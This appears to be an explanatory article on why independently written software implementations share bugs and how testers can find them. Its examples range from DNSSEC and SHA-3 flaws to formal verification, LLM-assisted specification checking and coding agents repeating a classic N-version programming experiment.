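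All 11 server programs that they tested were vulnerable, although two were versions of Windows Server. Cloudflare, Google, OpenDNS and Quad9 confirmed that their public resolvers were vulnerable too. The time lost varied widely:

| Resolver | Approximate delay from one response | Why it differed |
|---|---|---|
| BIND 9 | 16 hours | Searched the whole list of keys again before each check |
| Unbound | 17 minutes | Asked for the data five more times after failing |
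| Akamai CacheServe | 3 minutes | |
| PowerDNS | 3 minutes | |
| Knot | 51 seconds | Stored at most 126 keys |
| dnsmasq | 2 seconds | Had a small message buffer |

Comparing the resolvers' answers would not have revealed the flaw, because none of the signatures is valid and every resolver eventually returned an error, as it should. Comparing their speeds would have revealed a difference, but BIND and Unbound would have looked like the faulty programs. With its repeated requests turned off, Unbound took 176 seconds, about as long as PowerDNS and CacheServe. A tester could have fixed that difference and concluded that three minutes was normal.

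KeyTrap affected every resolver that checked signatures. Knot, dnsmasq and unwind were less affected because they had small buffers, but this protection was accidental. Knot's developers considered the small buffer size a bug and removed the limit in the same version that fixed KeyTrap.

Heftrig and colleagues note that every patch breaks the standard in some way, because it limits how much checking a resolver will do. A perfect conformance test would therefore have failed the patched resolvers and passed the vulnerable ones. Akamai's final patch, for example, allows at most four keys with the same tag and 16 failed signature checks, and sets a separate limit for queries that request every type of record. These limits should cause little trouble, since the researchers found only two domains among the million most popular with keys that shared a tag, and neither had more than two such keys.

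Developers reached these limits by trial and error. Akamai first allowed 32 failed checks per query, but an attacker could spread the work over many queries. BIND's developers allowed no failures, so the researchers attacked with hashes instead of signatures. A domain's parent publishes hashes of the domain's keys, and the standard is unclear about how many of them a resolver must check. Every team in the study had interpreted it to mean checking every hash against every key, which took up to 1,841,449 calculations for one request.

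The rule about trying every key dates from 1999. Some DNS experts had worried about keys with the same tag, and a student had looked for a way to exploit them, but nobody had demonstrated a practical attack. Heftrig and colleagues found one by asking what would happen if a resolver followed several of the standard's rules at once. Researchers can also find mistakes in a standard by testing it together with its implementations, as the JEST team did for JavaScript.

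### Recent flaws in HTTP/2 and HTTP/3

Newer web protocols have had similar problems. HTTP/2 lets a browser send many requests over one connection, and either side can cancel a request by resetting it. In August 2025, researchers at Tel Aviv University disclosed MadeYouReset, an attack that sends malformed messages to make a server cancel requests itself. The cancelled requests no longer count towards the connection's limit, but some servers still work on them, so an attacker can keep adding more.

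CERT/CC reported that many implementations were vulnerable, and blamed a mismatch between the HTTP/2 specification and the way servers work internally. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-8671* instead describes a common implementation weakness, not a protocol bug. The flaw is closest to an omission, since the specification allows the cancellations and a server needs its own safeguard against too many of them. Forster, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) explain in *MadeYouReset* that Cloudflare's defences against a similar attack from 2023 also stopped this one. A safe server and a vulnerable one may both correctly cancel the same malformed request, so a tester would have to compare how much work they do afterwards to find the flaw.

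In October 2026, the security company FoxIO disclosed flaws in seven implementations of HTTP/3 that attackers can exploit through QPACK, the protocol's method for compressing request headers. *New QPACK Flaws Can Crash HTTP/3 Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that expanding a malicious header can use up to 4,000 times as much memory as the data the attacker sends, and that three of the seven implementations had no patch yet. *QPACK Flaws Let Attackers Crash HTTP/3 Servers* (Ferris, 2026) lists quic-go, quiche and lsquic among those with patches. These three are written in Go, Rust and C, so copied code is an unlikely explanation. A tester who compared only the expanded headers could find them identical and correct while every server ran out of memory.

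## How do shared code, textbook algorithms and common test suites spread a bug?

Developers can also end up with the same bug because they copied the same code, followed the same published algorithm or relied on the same tests. Copied code is the easiest of these causes to trace. It can also make a comparison worthless, because a tester who compares five products containing the same library is mostly comparing that library with itself.

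### One line of code in Python and PHP

In 2012, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose a design called Keccak for its standard hash function SHA-3, and several software projects adopted the code that Keccak's designers had published. Red Hat's *Bug 2140200 (CVE-2022-37454)* (2022) lists bug reports for Python, PHP, PyPy, pysha3 and a Ruby library, all for one mistake in that code. The mistake dated from January 2011 and went unnoticed until 2022. An attacker could use it to run code on a computer that hashed a malicious file.

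SHA-3 works through a message in blocks, which are 144 bytes long in the variant called SHA3-224. Programs often supply a message in pieces, so the code keeps any incomplete block until the next piece arrives. The faulty lines decide how much of the new piece to add to that block. With simpler names, they are:

```c
n = (unsigned int) remaining;
if (n + used > block)
    n = block - used;
```

Here `remaining` is the number of bytes left in the new piece, `used` is the number already waiting, and `block` is the block size. If the new bytes don't fit, `n` should shrink to the space that is left. But `n` and `used` are 32-bit numbers, which can't exceed 4,294,967,295, and a larger sum starts again from 0. With one byte already waiting, the code behaves like this:

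| Length of the new piece | `n + used` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bytes | 101 | Adds 100 bytes (correct) |
| 200 bytes | 201 | Adds 143 bytes, then starts a new block (correct) |
| 4,294,967,295 bytes | 0 | Writes the whole piece, far past the end of the block |
| 4,294,967,296 bytes | 1 | Adds 0 bytes, over and over |

*How the SHA-3 Buffer Overflow Was Found using KLEE* (Mouha, 2024) shows that comparing `n` with `block - used` is not a complete repair. It avoids the faulty addition, but the code still converts the length of a piece to 32 bits, which turns a length of exactly 4 GiB (2³² bytes) into 0. The final version compares the full 64-bit length. Keccak's designers had used a 64-bit variable in their earlier submissions, which did not have the bug.

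Comparing PHP with the Ruby library would not have helped a tester. If the oversized write crashes a program, the tester can see that without a comparison. If it doesn't, both can return the same wrong hash. Suppose the message is 4 GiB of zeros, supplied as one byte and then the rest, and the program is allowed to write to the memory beyond the block. The code XORs the message into that memory, which changes nothing because the message is all zeros, and the count of waiting bytes wraps round to 0. Every program that contains this code then returns the hash of an empty message.

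OpenSSL's SHA-3 code has a separate origin and does not have the bug. If a test compared it with PHP, pysha3 and the Ruby library and went with the majority, OpenSSL's correct output would lose three to one. Python's output could match either side, depending on its version and how it was built, so a tester needs to know both before counting it as a separate implementation. A patch to version 3.9 made Python use OpenSSL's SHA-3 where available, version 3.11 replaced the Keccak team's code with another implementation, and Red Hat's own build uses only OpenSSL.

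Even a comparison with OpenSSL would reveal the bug only with the right input. With *x* bytes waiting, only *x* lengths below 4 GiB cause the oversized write. For SHA3-224, *x* is at most 143, so a random length has at most a 1 in 30 million chance of causing it. At one test per second, 30 million tests take almost a year. Mouha instead used symbolic execution, the technique behind SymCerts, to check whether processing input in two pieces always leaves as many bytes waiting as processing it in one. The tool found a counterexample in about a second.

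### Algorithms that developers learn or borrow

Regehr half expected to find compilers that shared a bug because their developers had followed the same flawed textbook, but he never did. Binary search, a much shorter program, provides an example. It finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle item, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating. Jon Bentley proved the version in his book *Programming Pearls* (1986) correct and then tested it. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) reports that Bentley's version contained a bug, and that the one he himself wrote for Java's standard library contained the same bug. Bloch had attended Bentley's algorithms lectures as a PhD student.

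Both versions calculate the middle position as `(low + high) / 2`, where `low` and `high` mark the ends of the part still to search. These are signed 32-bit numbers, so their sum can't exceed 2,147,483,647. Suppose the list has 1.5 billion items and the target is in the upper half. After one step, `low` is 750,000,000 and `high` is 1,499,999,999. Their sum, 2,249,999,999, is too large and wraps round to −2,044,967,297. The program then looks for the middle item at about position −1.02 billion instead of 1.12 billion. Java stops with an error, while a C program may do anything. Half the searches of this list fail, but every search of a list with fewer than a billion items succeeds.

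Bentley's proof did not reveal the problem because it treated the middle as the average of two ordinary integers, which have no upper limit. His tests did not reveal it because, as Bloch points out, nobody in the 1980s could imagine a list that long. The Java bug lasted about nine years before it broke someone's program. A tester who compared the two versions on lists of up to a million items would have found that both gave the same correct results, but that would have been no evidence that they worked on a list of 1.5 billion.

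The usual fix is `low + (high - low) / 2`, which avoids the oversized sum by subtracting first, much as the SHA-3 fix does. Bloch's original suggestion for C was also faulty because it still added two signed numbers, and C leaves the result undefined if the sum is too large. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader at Nokia pointed this out.

Developers also borrow newer algorithms directly from each other's software. Tim Peters designed the sorting algorithm TimSort for Python in 2002, and Java and Android later adopted it. While trying to prove Java's version correct, de Gouw and de Boer found that it could crash and that Python's version already had the same bug.

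TimSort divides a list into sorted stretches called runs, then merges them. A fixed-size array holds the lengths of the runs waiting to be merged. The array is large enough if every run is longer than the next two combined, because the lengths then grow so quickly that a list can hold only a few runs. Each time a new run arrives, the code merges runs to restore this rule, but it checks only the most recent ones. Suppose the waiting runs have lengths 110, 80, 25 and 20, and a run of 30 arrives. The code merges the 25 and the 20, which leaves 110, 80, 45 and 30. The last three satisfy the rule, so the code stops merging, but 110 is less than 80 + 45. A carefully arranged list can break the rule often enough to overfill the array.

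Python's array had much more spare room, so no existing computer could hold a list long enough to overfill it. Sorting the right list in both Java and Python would therefore have exposed the bug, even though both programs contained it, but such a list was hard to find. CWI, the Dutch research institute that announced the discovery, notes that an earlier attempt to fix Java's version had failed. *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015) presents a corrected version that is just as fast, with a machine-checked proof that the bug is gone.

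### One test suite, one set of gaps

A common test suite removes the same bugs from every implementation that has to pass it, but it also leaves the same behavior untested in all of them.

NIST required each team in the SHA-3 competition to submit a reference implementation and *test vectors*, which are inputs paired with their expected outputs. Mouha, Raunak and colleagues (2018) later applied new tests to 86 of these implementations and found bugs in 41. By Mouha's count, the bugs affected 24 of the 51 first-round candidates and two of the five finalists. Mouha has since found bugs in two more finalists, Keccak and Grøstl.

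The new tests needed no expected outputs. Changing any bit of a message should change its hash, but 19 implementations failed this test. Changing bits beyond the end of the message should have no effect, and 17 failed. A third test, which supplied a message in two pieces and checked that the hash matched the one for the whole message, produced 32 failures. *Finding Bugs and Features Using Cryptographically-Informed Functional Testing*, by Fenzi, Gilcher and Virdia, reports these counts, which overlap because some implementations failed more than one test.

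The most serious bug was in BLAKE, another finalist. If a program supplied 48 bytes and then 64 more, BLAKE's code left the first 48 out of the hash. Anyone could therefore change those bytes without changing the hash. The bug was in every implementation that BLAKE's designers had submitted, so comparing them would not have revealed it, and it went undiscovered for seven years.

Mouha, Raunak and colleagues also used *combinatorial testing* to cut the number of tests by several orders of magnitude without missing any of the faults. This method covers every combination of values for a few settings at a time, rather than for all of them at once. For example, ten yes-or-no settings have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests include every combination of values for every pair of settings. Testers can therefore examine more of the settings they have thought of, but the method doesn't add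 any they have overlooked.

Mistakes in a reference implementation can also end up in the test vectors. Fenzi and colleagues note that developers often use the reference code to generate the expected outputs for later implementations. If the reference code is wrong on a test input, a correct implementation fails the test, and its developers may change it to match the wrong output.

NIST's programme for validating commercial cryptographic software tested no message longer than 65,535 bits, or about 8 kilobytes. Mouha and Celi (2020), in *Extending NIST's CAVP Testing of Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*, found that 11 of the 12 hash functions in Apple's CoreCrypto library ran forever on messages of about 4 GiB. All 11 used the same code to divide messages into blocks, and that code discarded the upper half of a 64-bit length. The twelfth, MD2, used separate code. Every version of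 the library with a current NIST validation had the bug.

Mouha and Celi proposed a Large Data Test to fill this gap. Mouha reports that it has since detected bugs in the SHA-3 code of GnuPG, an encryption program, and in Mozilla's NSS. But the test supplies the whole message at once, so it can't catch the bug in Python and PHP, which occurs only when a shorter piece of the message is supplied first. Mouha has proposed a further test for that bug. Passing NIST's original tests made validated products more alike on messages of up to 8 kilobytes, but gave no assurance about how they handled 4 GiB messages or unusual sequences of pieces.

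A simple model shows how much the choice of tests matters. Suppose there are 100 mistakes a team might make, and each of three teams has a 20 per cent chance of making each one, independently of the others. A test suite catches 80 of the 100, chosen at random.

| Testing | Mistakes left in each program | Expected mistakes common to all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.8 |
| All teams use the same suite | 4 | 0.16 |
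| Each team uses a separately written suite | 4 | 0.0064 |
| All teams use all three suites | 0.16 | 0.0064 |

Testing three programs with one common suite leaves each as reliable as separate suites would, but 25 times as many mistakes are common to all three. A mistake survives in every program if the common suite misses it, whereas three separate suites would all have to miss it. Teams can share tests without this harm if they write their suites separately and then pool them. The number of common mistakes stays as low as with separate suites, and each program has far fewer mistakes of its own. Real suites would do less well because teams tend to overlook the same things.

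### Auditing a set of implementations

The Ethereum blockchain network depends on having several implementations. Each computer in the network runs a program called a client, and separate teams write clients in different languages so that one bug is unlikely to affect them all. According to Ethereum's page on *client diversity*, if clients have roughly even shares of the network, most of them are unlikely to have the same problem. Whether that is true depends on what the clients have in common.

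Counting each client's share of a network separately can hide how much code the clients have in common. Jönsson reported in *The State of Software Diversity in the Software Supply Chain of Ethereum* (2022) that 84 per cent of the computers processing Ethereum transactions ran the Geth client and 7 per cent ran Erigon. Erigon began as a modified copy of Geth, so more than 90 per cent of those computers ran code with a common origin.

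Jönsson built six clients, extracted the list of outside packages each one used, and compared the two clients written in each language. In the Go clients, 97 per cent of Geth's packages were also in Prysm. The Java clients shared 69 per cent of Besu's packages and 60 per cent of Teku's. The Rust clients shared 43 per cent of OpenEthereum's packages and 35 per cent of Lighthouse's.

These percentages don't show how many separate implementations a tester has. In each pair, one client processes transactions and the other helps the network agree on the results, so a tester would not normally compare them. A tester would instead compare Geth with Besu, which are written in different languages and take their packages from different collections. The percentages also count every package equally, although a logging package is much less likely than a cryptographic one to make two clients calculate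 the same wrong result.

Comparing packages within each language also misses code shared across languages. Ethereum clients use a method called KZG to check large amounts of data against a short cryptographic value. pkg.go.dev's *c-kzg-4844* (2024) describes a C library for this, with *bindings* that let programs in C#, Go, Java, Nim, Python, Rust and Node.js call it. Its stated purpose is to save client developers from rewriting these functions. Five clients in five languages could therefore all run the same C code.

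A tester can audit a set of implementations by tracing five kinds of connection. Here is what that reveals about KZG:

| Connection | Where to look | What Ethereum's KZG libraries have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Code ancestry | Repository history, copyright notices, matching source text | All the c-kzg-4844 bindings call the same C code |
| Dependencies | Package lists, and compiled libraries that they may omit | c-kzg-4844 relies on another library, blst, for its underlying calculations |
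| Authors | Commit records and publishers' names | One group, crate-crypto, publishes both the Go and the Rust alternatives |
| Algorithms | Code comments, citations and pseudocode in the specification | The libraries implement functions from the same two Ethereum proposals |
| Tests | Test folders and automated build settings | All the c-kzg-4844 bindings use the same reference tests |

The information about blst comes from Rust Digger's *c kzg*, and that about tests comes from Docs.rs' *c-kzg 2.0.0*. zkSecurity's *Audit of PeerDAS KZG libraries* covers the C, Go and Rust libraries.

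Implementations therefore have to be counted separately for each component. For KZG, there are three libraries from two publishers, however many clients use them. A tester looking for KZG bugs should group the clients by library and give each group one vote. The count may be higher for the code that processes transactions, since each team could have written its own, but Geth and Erigon should not automatically count as two there. Because the reference tests are shared, even separate KZG libraries may have been tested on exactly the same inputs.

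The same grouping helps estimate the damage a bug could do. Jönsson notes that a critical bug in a client could take the network offline if more than a third of the computers responsible for agreement run that client. A bug in a shared library could have the same effect even if no single client runs on more than a third of those computers.

Developers can make such audits easier by publishing a *software bill of materials*, a list of every direct and indirect dependency. *Security Review of Ethereum Beacon Clients* (2021) recommends this because Lighthouse and Prysm each depended on hundreds of outside projects. Even with this list, auditors may not know which code runs. For example, the source code of go-ethereum (Geth) refers to both a Go library and the C library c-kzg-4844, and a build setting determines whether the C library is included.

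An audit can also go out of date quickly. zkSecurity's review initially included the Node.js bindings for c-kzg-4844 because its organisers believed a client used them. They later found the client had switched entirely to the Rust library.

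## How can a bug that every implementation shares be found?

A tester can find a bug that every implementation shares only by judging the outputs against something other than another implementation. That could be the specification, a mathematical proof, a rule that links two outputs of one program, or a person who checks the answers. Each of these has gaps of its own:

| What supplies the verdict | Shared bugs that still escape |
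|---|---|
| A program derived from the specification | Those that the specification itself requires |
| A machine-checked proof | Those in the formal definitions, or in code that the proof doesn't cover |
| Two outputs of one program that must match | Those that affect both outputs in the same way |
| A reader who compares each rule with the code | Those that involve rules the reader misunderstands |
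| A person who checks a random sample of answers | Those too rare to appear in the sample |

### Running the specification

RFCcert takes its verdicts from the text of the certificate standard. *JEST* does something similar for JavaScript. The JavaScript standard, ECMAScript, describes most operations as numbered steps in English, and these are precise enough for a tool to turn them into an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. JEST uses this interpreter as one more implementation:

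1. It generates short JavaScript programs, favouring those that reach steps of the standard that its earlier programs missed.
2. It runs each program on the interpreter and records the result, including any error and the final values of the variables.
3. It adds checks for that result to the program.
4. It runs the program on four JavaScript engines: V8 (from Google), GraalJS, QuickJS and Moddable XS.

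If one or two engines fail the checks, JEST suspects the engines. If most of them fail, it suspects the standard.

One test evaluates `42 == obj`, where `obj` is an object that throws an error when JavaScript tries to convert it to a plain value. At this step, the 2020 standard lacked the question mark that indicates an engine should pass such an error on, so under a literal reading the error was ignored and the comparison was false. The engines all threw the error, as the standard's committee had intended. The mistake had been in the standard since 2015, and comparing the engines with each other would not have revealed it.

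The researchers ran the tests, then checked by hand whether the engines or the standard were wrong:

| Engines that failed | Engine bugs | Bugs in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 17 |
| Total | 44 | 27 |

Unlike Csmith, JEST could have detected a bug that all four engines shared. It found 44 engine bugs, but none affected more than two engines. If those bugs were a random sample, this would suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 7 per cent of such bugs affect three or more engines.

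But that result depends on whether people blame the standard or the engines. The 2015 standard stopped giving anonymous functions a `name` property, yet three of the four engines went on creating one. The committee treated this as a mistake in the standard and changed the text. V8 had followed the old text, and its developers agreed to change it. As with `INT_MIN % -1` in C, agreement among implementations helped determine what counted as correct. If the committee had kept its text, the same behavior would have counted as a bug that three engines shared.

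JEST can't detect a mistake that every engine copies from the standard. It found only two bugs in V8, and both occurred because V8 followed errors in the standard. If the other three engines had followed those errors too, every engine would have passed the tests. An executable version of the DNSSEC standard would have tried every key, as the resolvers vulnerable to KeyTrap did.

The tests also reached only about 88 per cent of the steps in the part of the standard that JEST covers. The researchers used V8's syntax checker to filter the programs, so a valid program that V8 rejected would never have become a test.

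### Proving an implementation correct

Unlike a single test, a proof can cover every input. CompCert's developers proved that much of their compiler preserves the meaning of any program it translates. The proof relies on mathematical definitions of C and the processor, so it can rule out a mistake even if every other compiler makes it.

Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert with Csmith. As of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors. They found none of the optimisation bugs that they had found in every other compiler.

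Earlier versions of CompCert had bugs, including six in front-end code that the proof didn't cover. One of the six compiled `-1 <= (1 && x)` to 0. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover more of that code.

Two more bugs came from an incomplete definition of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field holds only values from −32,768 to 32,767. The definition omitted this limit, so the proof was valid only for a processor without it. CompCert's developers had assumed that the assembler, the tool that turns instructions into machine code, would catch such numbers, and it did. But if several teams used the same incomplete definition, they could all prove their compilers correct and still share a bug.

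The standard for certificates, RFC 5280, is written in English, so someone first has to decide what it means. In *ARMOR*, Debnath, Jenkins and colleagues wrote a formal version of a large part of the standard and built a validator with machine-checked proofs that most of its components follow that version. They then compared the validator with 11 others on two million real certificate chains and two million frankencerts.

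ARMOR rejected 5,053 of the real chains because they contained a certificate with the serial number 0. Of the eleven other validators, only CERES also disallowed that number. Debnath, Chau and Chowdhury (2021) built CERES for *On Re-engineering the X.509 PKI with Executable Specification for Better Implementation Guarantees* by turning the standard's rules into logical formulas that a solver can check. All three also worked on ARMOR, so the agreement between the two validators is weak evidence that they read the standard correctly.

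It isn't clear that the other ten are wrong. RFC 5280 requires a serial number to be positive, which excludes 0, but it also tells certificate authorities to make the number non-negative, which allows 0. A clearer shared omission is that the same ten validators don't enforce the standard's requirement that text in a name have at least one character.

ARMOR also wrongly rejected five real chains. Its developers had misstated a rule about where to find lists of revoked certificates, and their proof showed only that the code followed the misstated rule. They discovered the error by comparing ARMOR with the other validators. Ten of those accepted the chains, but CERES also rejected them, possibly for a different reason. If they had compared ARMOR only with CERES, they would have seen no disagreement about these chains.

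*Towards Practical, End-to-End Formally Verified X.509 Certificate Validators with Verdict* (Lin, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2025) presents a validator that accepts any set of rules as its policy, so the researchers did not have to choose a single interpretation of the standard. They wrote policies to imitate 2020 versions of Chrome and Firefox and a 2024 version of OpenSSL. On more than 10 million real certificate chains, the imitations gave different results from the originals only seven times, because of a bug in OpenSSL.

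For each policy, they tried to prove that every chain it accepts meets a given requirement. If the policy doesn't enforce the requirement, the proof fails, whatever other validators do. The researchers tried 20 requirements from RFC 5280 and the rules that browser makers and certificate authorities have agreed on. Chrome's policy met 8, Firefox's met 10 and OpenSSL's met 11. None of the three enforced the following:

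- A website's certificate must explicitly list identifying a server among its purposes.
- A root certificate must not contain the extension that lists such purposes.
- If a root certificate identifies the key that signed it, it must do so only by that key's identifier.

A tester who compared the three programs would not have noticed these omissions. Most of the departures from the standards that the researchers found are not critical to security, and some are deliberate.

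Lin and colleagues still have to trust their own specification. They also show why validators based on formal methods need ordinary testing. On a suite of 5,286 difficult test cases, one such validator, CERES, gave the wrong result for 490, and the parser in another, ARMOR, rejected every root certificate.

### Checking a program against itself

Without a formal specification, a tester can still check rules that link one output to another. The tests that found bugs in the SHA-3 candidates checked, for example, that changing a bit of a message changed its hash.

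*Equivalence modulo inputs* applies the same idea to compilers. The tester runs a program on one input, notes which statements never execute, and deletes some of them. For that input, the shorter program must give the same output as the original. If the outputs differ, the compiler has mistranslated at least one of the programs. Deleting these statements can expose a bug because the compiler optimises the code before it runs, so even statements that never execute can affect the optimisation.

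This method could have caught the pointer error that GCC and LLVM share. Both compilers produced a program that printed `a=0 x=0`. The body of each of its two `if` statements sets `a` to 100, so `a=0` shows that neither body ran. If a tester deletes both `if` statements, the program writes 15 into `x` using its address and should print `a=0 x=15`. A compiler that handles the shorter program correctly would therefore give a different output than before, so the tester could detect the bug without a second compiler.

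The method would not have caught the error that Ubuntu's GCC made with `x > y`. The function has no unused statements to delete, and changing code elsewhere would probably not have made the compiler convert the two bytes properly.

*Translation validation* checks the result of each optimisation. *Escaping the Quicksand* (2026) cites Alive2, a tool that does this for LLVM. Alive2 turns a piece of code in LLVM's intermediate representation into formulas, one for the version before an optimisation and one for the version after. A solver searches for an input on which the new version does something the old one could not.

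A solver could expose the LLVM bug that shortened `(x==0)||(x<-3)` to `x<-3` by finding the counterexample `x` = 0, even if every other compiler had the same bug.

Alive2 follows loops for only a limited number of steps, so it may miss an error that appears later. It can't detect a front end's misreading of C, because it checks the code only after the front end has translated it. Somebody also has to supply exact rules for the intermediate representation, and LLVM lacked such rules in the pointer example.

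### Reading the rules one at a time

SymCerts searched a library's formulas for missing checks, which did not require a second library. Language models now make it practical to compare code with a specification one rule at a time. *VSPECTOR* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2026) did this for two processors, CVA6 and the faster, more complex XiangShan. Both follow RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor can carry out.

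Testers normally run generated programs on both the processor design and a software simulator, which serves as the reference model, and compare the results. VSpector instead uses a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in four stages:

1. The model reads four RISC-V documents section by section and extracts 5,798 separate rules.
2. For each rule that applies to a processor, it searches the design for the code that implements the rule.
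3. It decides whether the code breaks the rule, and can ask for more code first.
4. It reviews each suspected violation twice, once against the full specification and once against the full design.

One of the rules concerns an instruction that makes the processor discard stored address translations for one virtual machine. In XiangShan, a virtual machine's number has 14 bits, and the processor must ignore the reserved bits above them. XiangShan ignored most of these but included two when it compared numbers. If software set either bit, the number matched no virtual machine, and the processor kept the outdated translations. The model had to combine information from four files to find this bug.

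Across both processors, the results were as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Rule checks (2,400 for CVA6 and 3,285 for XiangShan) | 5,685 |
| Suspected violations | 1,083 |
| Left after both reviews | 217 |
| Real violations, according to the researchers | 148 |
| Distinct bugs | 73 |
| Bugs that nobody had reported before | 42 |

The developers have fixed 19 of the 42 new bugs and confirmed another 11. The checks and reviews cost $909, or about 16 cents per rule. Checking one rule at a time was important, because the model found only 34 of the 73 bugs when the researchers gave it whole sections containing the rules behind them.

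The researchers also ran DiveFuzz, a leading differential testing tool, for 24 hours on each processor. It generated 362,368 programs but found only two of the 73 bugs, neither of them new. This comparison favours VSpector, because the 73 are all bugs that VSpector found. DiveFuzz found six bugs in all, and VSpector did not report four of them. Six is a very small sample, but VSpector probably misses many other bugs too. The tools also had unequal computing time, since VSpector took about 20 minutes per rule, or roughly 80 days if it checked the rules one after another.

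The researchers then examined why differential testing would miss bugs in XiangShan. Its reference model is a simulator called NEMU, which the XiangShan team also maintains. They checked each of the 25 XiangShan bugs against NEMU's code:

| What NEMU does | Bugs | Can a comparison reveal them? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the same mistake | 9 | No, because the outputs match |
| Leaves out or simplifies the behaviour | 7 | No, because the test never compares it |
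| Follows the specification | 9 | Yes, but only with a carefully constructed program |

Running more programs could therefore expose at most nine of the 25 bugs, including the virtual machine bug. In one bug from the first group, XiangShan and NEMU both report the wrong kind of error for a certain type of misaligned memory access.

In one bug from the second group, XiangShan sometimes loses the interrupt that the processor should raise when a counter of its internal events overflows. NEMU always keeps these counters at zero, which the specification allows, so a direct comparison would flag every correct interrupt as an error. To prevent this, XiangShan's testing system copies the relevant bit from the processor into NEMU, so the test compares the bit with itself. Using Spike, the reference model for CVA6, would not have helped because it also keeps these counters at zero.

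This is unusually direct evidence of shared bugs, but it doesn't show that 36 per cent of all XiangShan's bugs are also in NEMU. XiangShan's developers already use NEMU for differential testing, which has probably removed some bugs that the two don't share and so raised the proportion of shared bugs among those that remain. The sample also includes only bugs that VSpector could find. The paper doesn't establish why both programs contain the same mistakes, but an obvious possible reason is that one team maintains both.

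VSpector has a similar weakness, because the same language model does both the checking and the reviewing. Jia and colleagues warn that a reviewer can repeat the checker's misreading. Of the 217 violations that survived both reviews, 69 were false alarms. In 24 of these, the model read the specification too strictly, and in 30 it misinterpreted the design. The other 15 were real contradictions in the code that don't arise in practice.

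People who inspect the reports can catch false alarms, but nobody checks the cases where the model wrongly decides that the code follows a rule. The researchers also didn't inspect the 866 suspected violations that the reviews rejected, some of which may have been real.

Using a language model to read the specification helps find shared bugs only if outputs are also checked against the specification. *DIFFSPEC* (Rao, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write tests from the specifications of eBPF and WebAssembly, two systems for running code safely. The model can get the expected output wrong, so the researchers looked for tests on which implementations disagreed, which cannot reveal a bug that all of them share. They found 1,901 such tests for eBPF, which led them to at least four bugs.

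### Checking a sample of unanimous answers

The simplest method is to pick some of the inputs on which every implementation agrees and work out the correct answers by hand. Even if this finds no errors, it puts an upper bound on how common shared errors are likely to be.

Suppose a share *p* of the unanimous answers are wrong, and a tester checks *n* of them at random. The probability of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a 95 per cent upper bound on *p*, set this equal to 0.05:

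(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If 300 checks reveal no errors, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 1 per cent of unanimous answers are wrong. At ten minutes per check, the 300 checks take 50 hours.

This is useful when shared errors are common, but not when they are rare:

| Unanimous answers that are wrong | Chance that 300 checks find at least one |
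|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% |

To show that the error rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million checks without an error. At ten minutes each, that is 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Shared failures can be this rare. In the missile experiment, on average, all three programs in a group failed together on about 1.1 tests in a million. Automating the checks would solve the problem, but it would require an oracle.

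The zero serial numbers that ARMOR rejected were more common, appearing in about 0.25 per cent of the real chains. A random sample of 300 would have had a 53 per cent chance of including at least one. The checker would also have had to notice the zero and know the rule. If checkers recognise only a share *s* of the errors they see, the upper bound rises to 3/(*sn*). At *s* = 0.5, a tester needs 600 checks to get the same 1 per cent bound.

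Even a 1 per cent bound on the error rate can allow many missed bugs. VSpector's model found no violation in about 4,600 of its 5,685 rule checks. If people inspected 300 of those at random and found no mistakes, up to about 46 could still be wrong, which is substantial compared with the 73 bugs that VSpector found.

The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the sample. An attacker can create a certificate that would almost never occur by chance, so a low error rate on ordinary certificates is weak evidence of security. A tester looking for missing checks would do better to examine 300 certificates that each break a different rule. The 3/*n* formula would no longer apply, because the sample wouldn't be random, but the tester would be much more likely to find a check that every validator lacks.

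## Do programs written by AI models fail together?

Programs written by AI models fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. In a repeat of the missile experiment, their failures overlapped even more than those of the students' programs had. Anyone with a specification can now easily use AI to generate several programs and compare them, but the comparison won't reveal a mistake that all the programs share.

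### The missile experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to *coding agents*, tools that let a language model write, run and correct code. They used five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with a total of 23 models, and asked each model for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 attempts. The prompt came with 15 worked examples and the function for comparing real numbers, but suggested no algorithm.

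As in 1986, each program had to pass 200 random tests, and 48 did. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong output. The 48 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A new Python program served as the oracle, and the definition of a failure was unchanged.

Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently. The *z*-statistic was 29.20, far above the 2.576 needed to reject independence.

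The observed number of coincident failures is only 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times in 1986. This makes the agents' programs look more independent than they were, because one very poor program failed 10,469 tests, and chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the 115 expected coincident failures. The gap is much wider among the Rust programs, which did not include that program and had 419 coincident failures against 4.91 expected. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reanalyses the data and reaches the same conclusion, with slightly different counts for each language.

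### One mistake in many programs

The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. Eight of those programs were in Rust, five in Python and five in Pascal. The remaining 10 coincident failures came from one other pair of programs.

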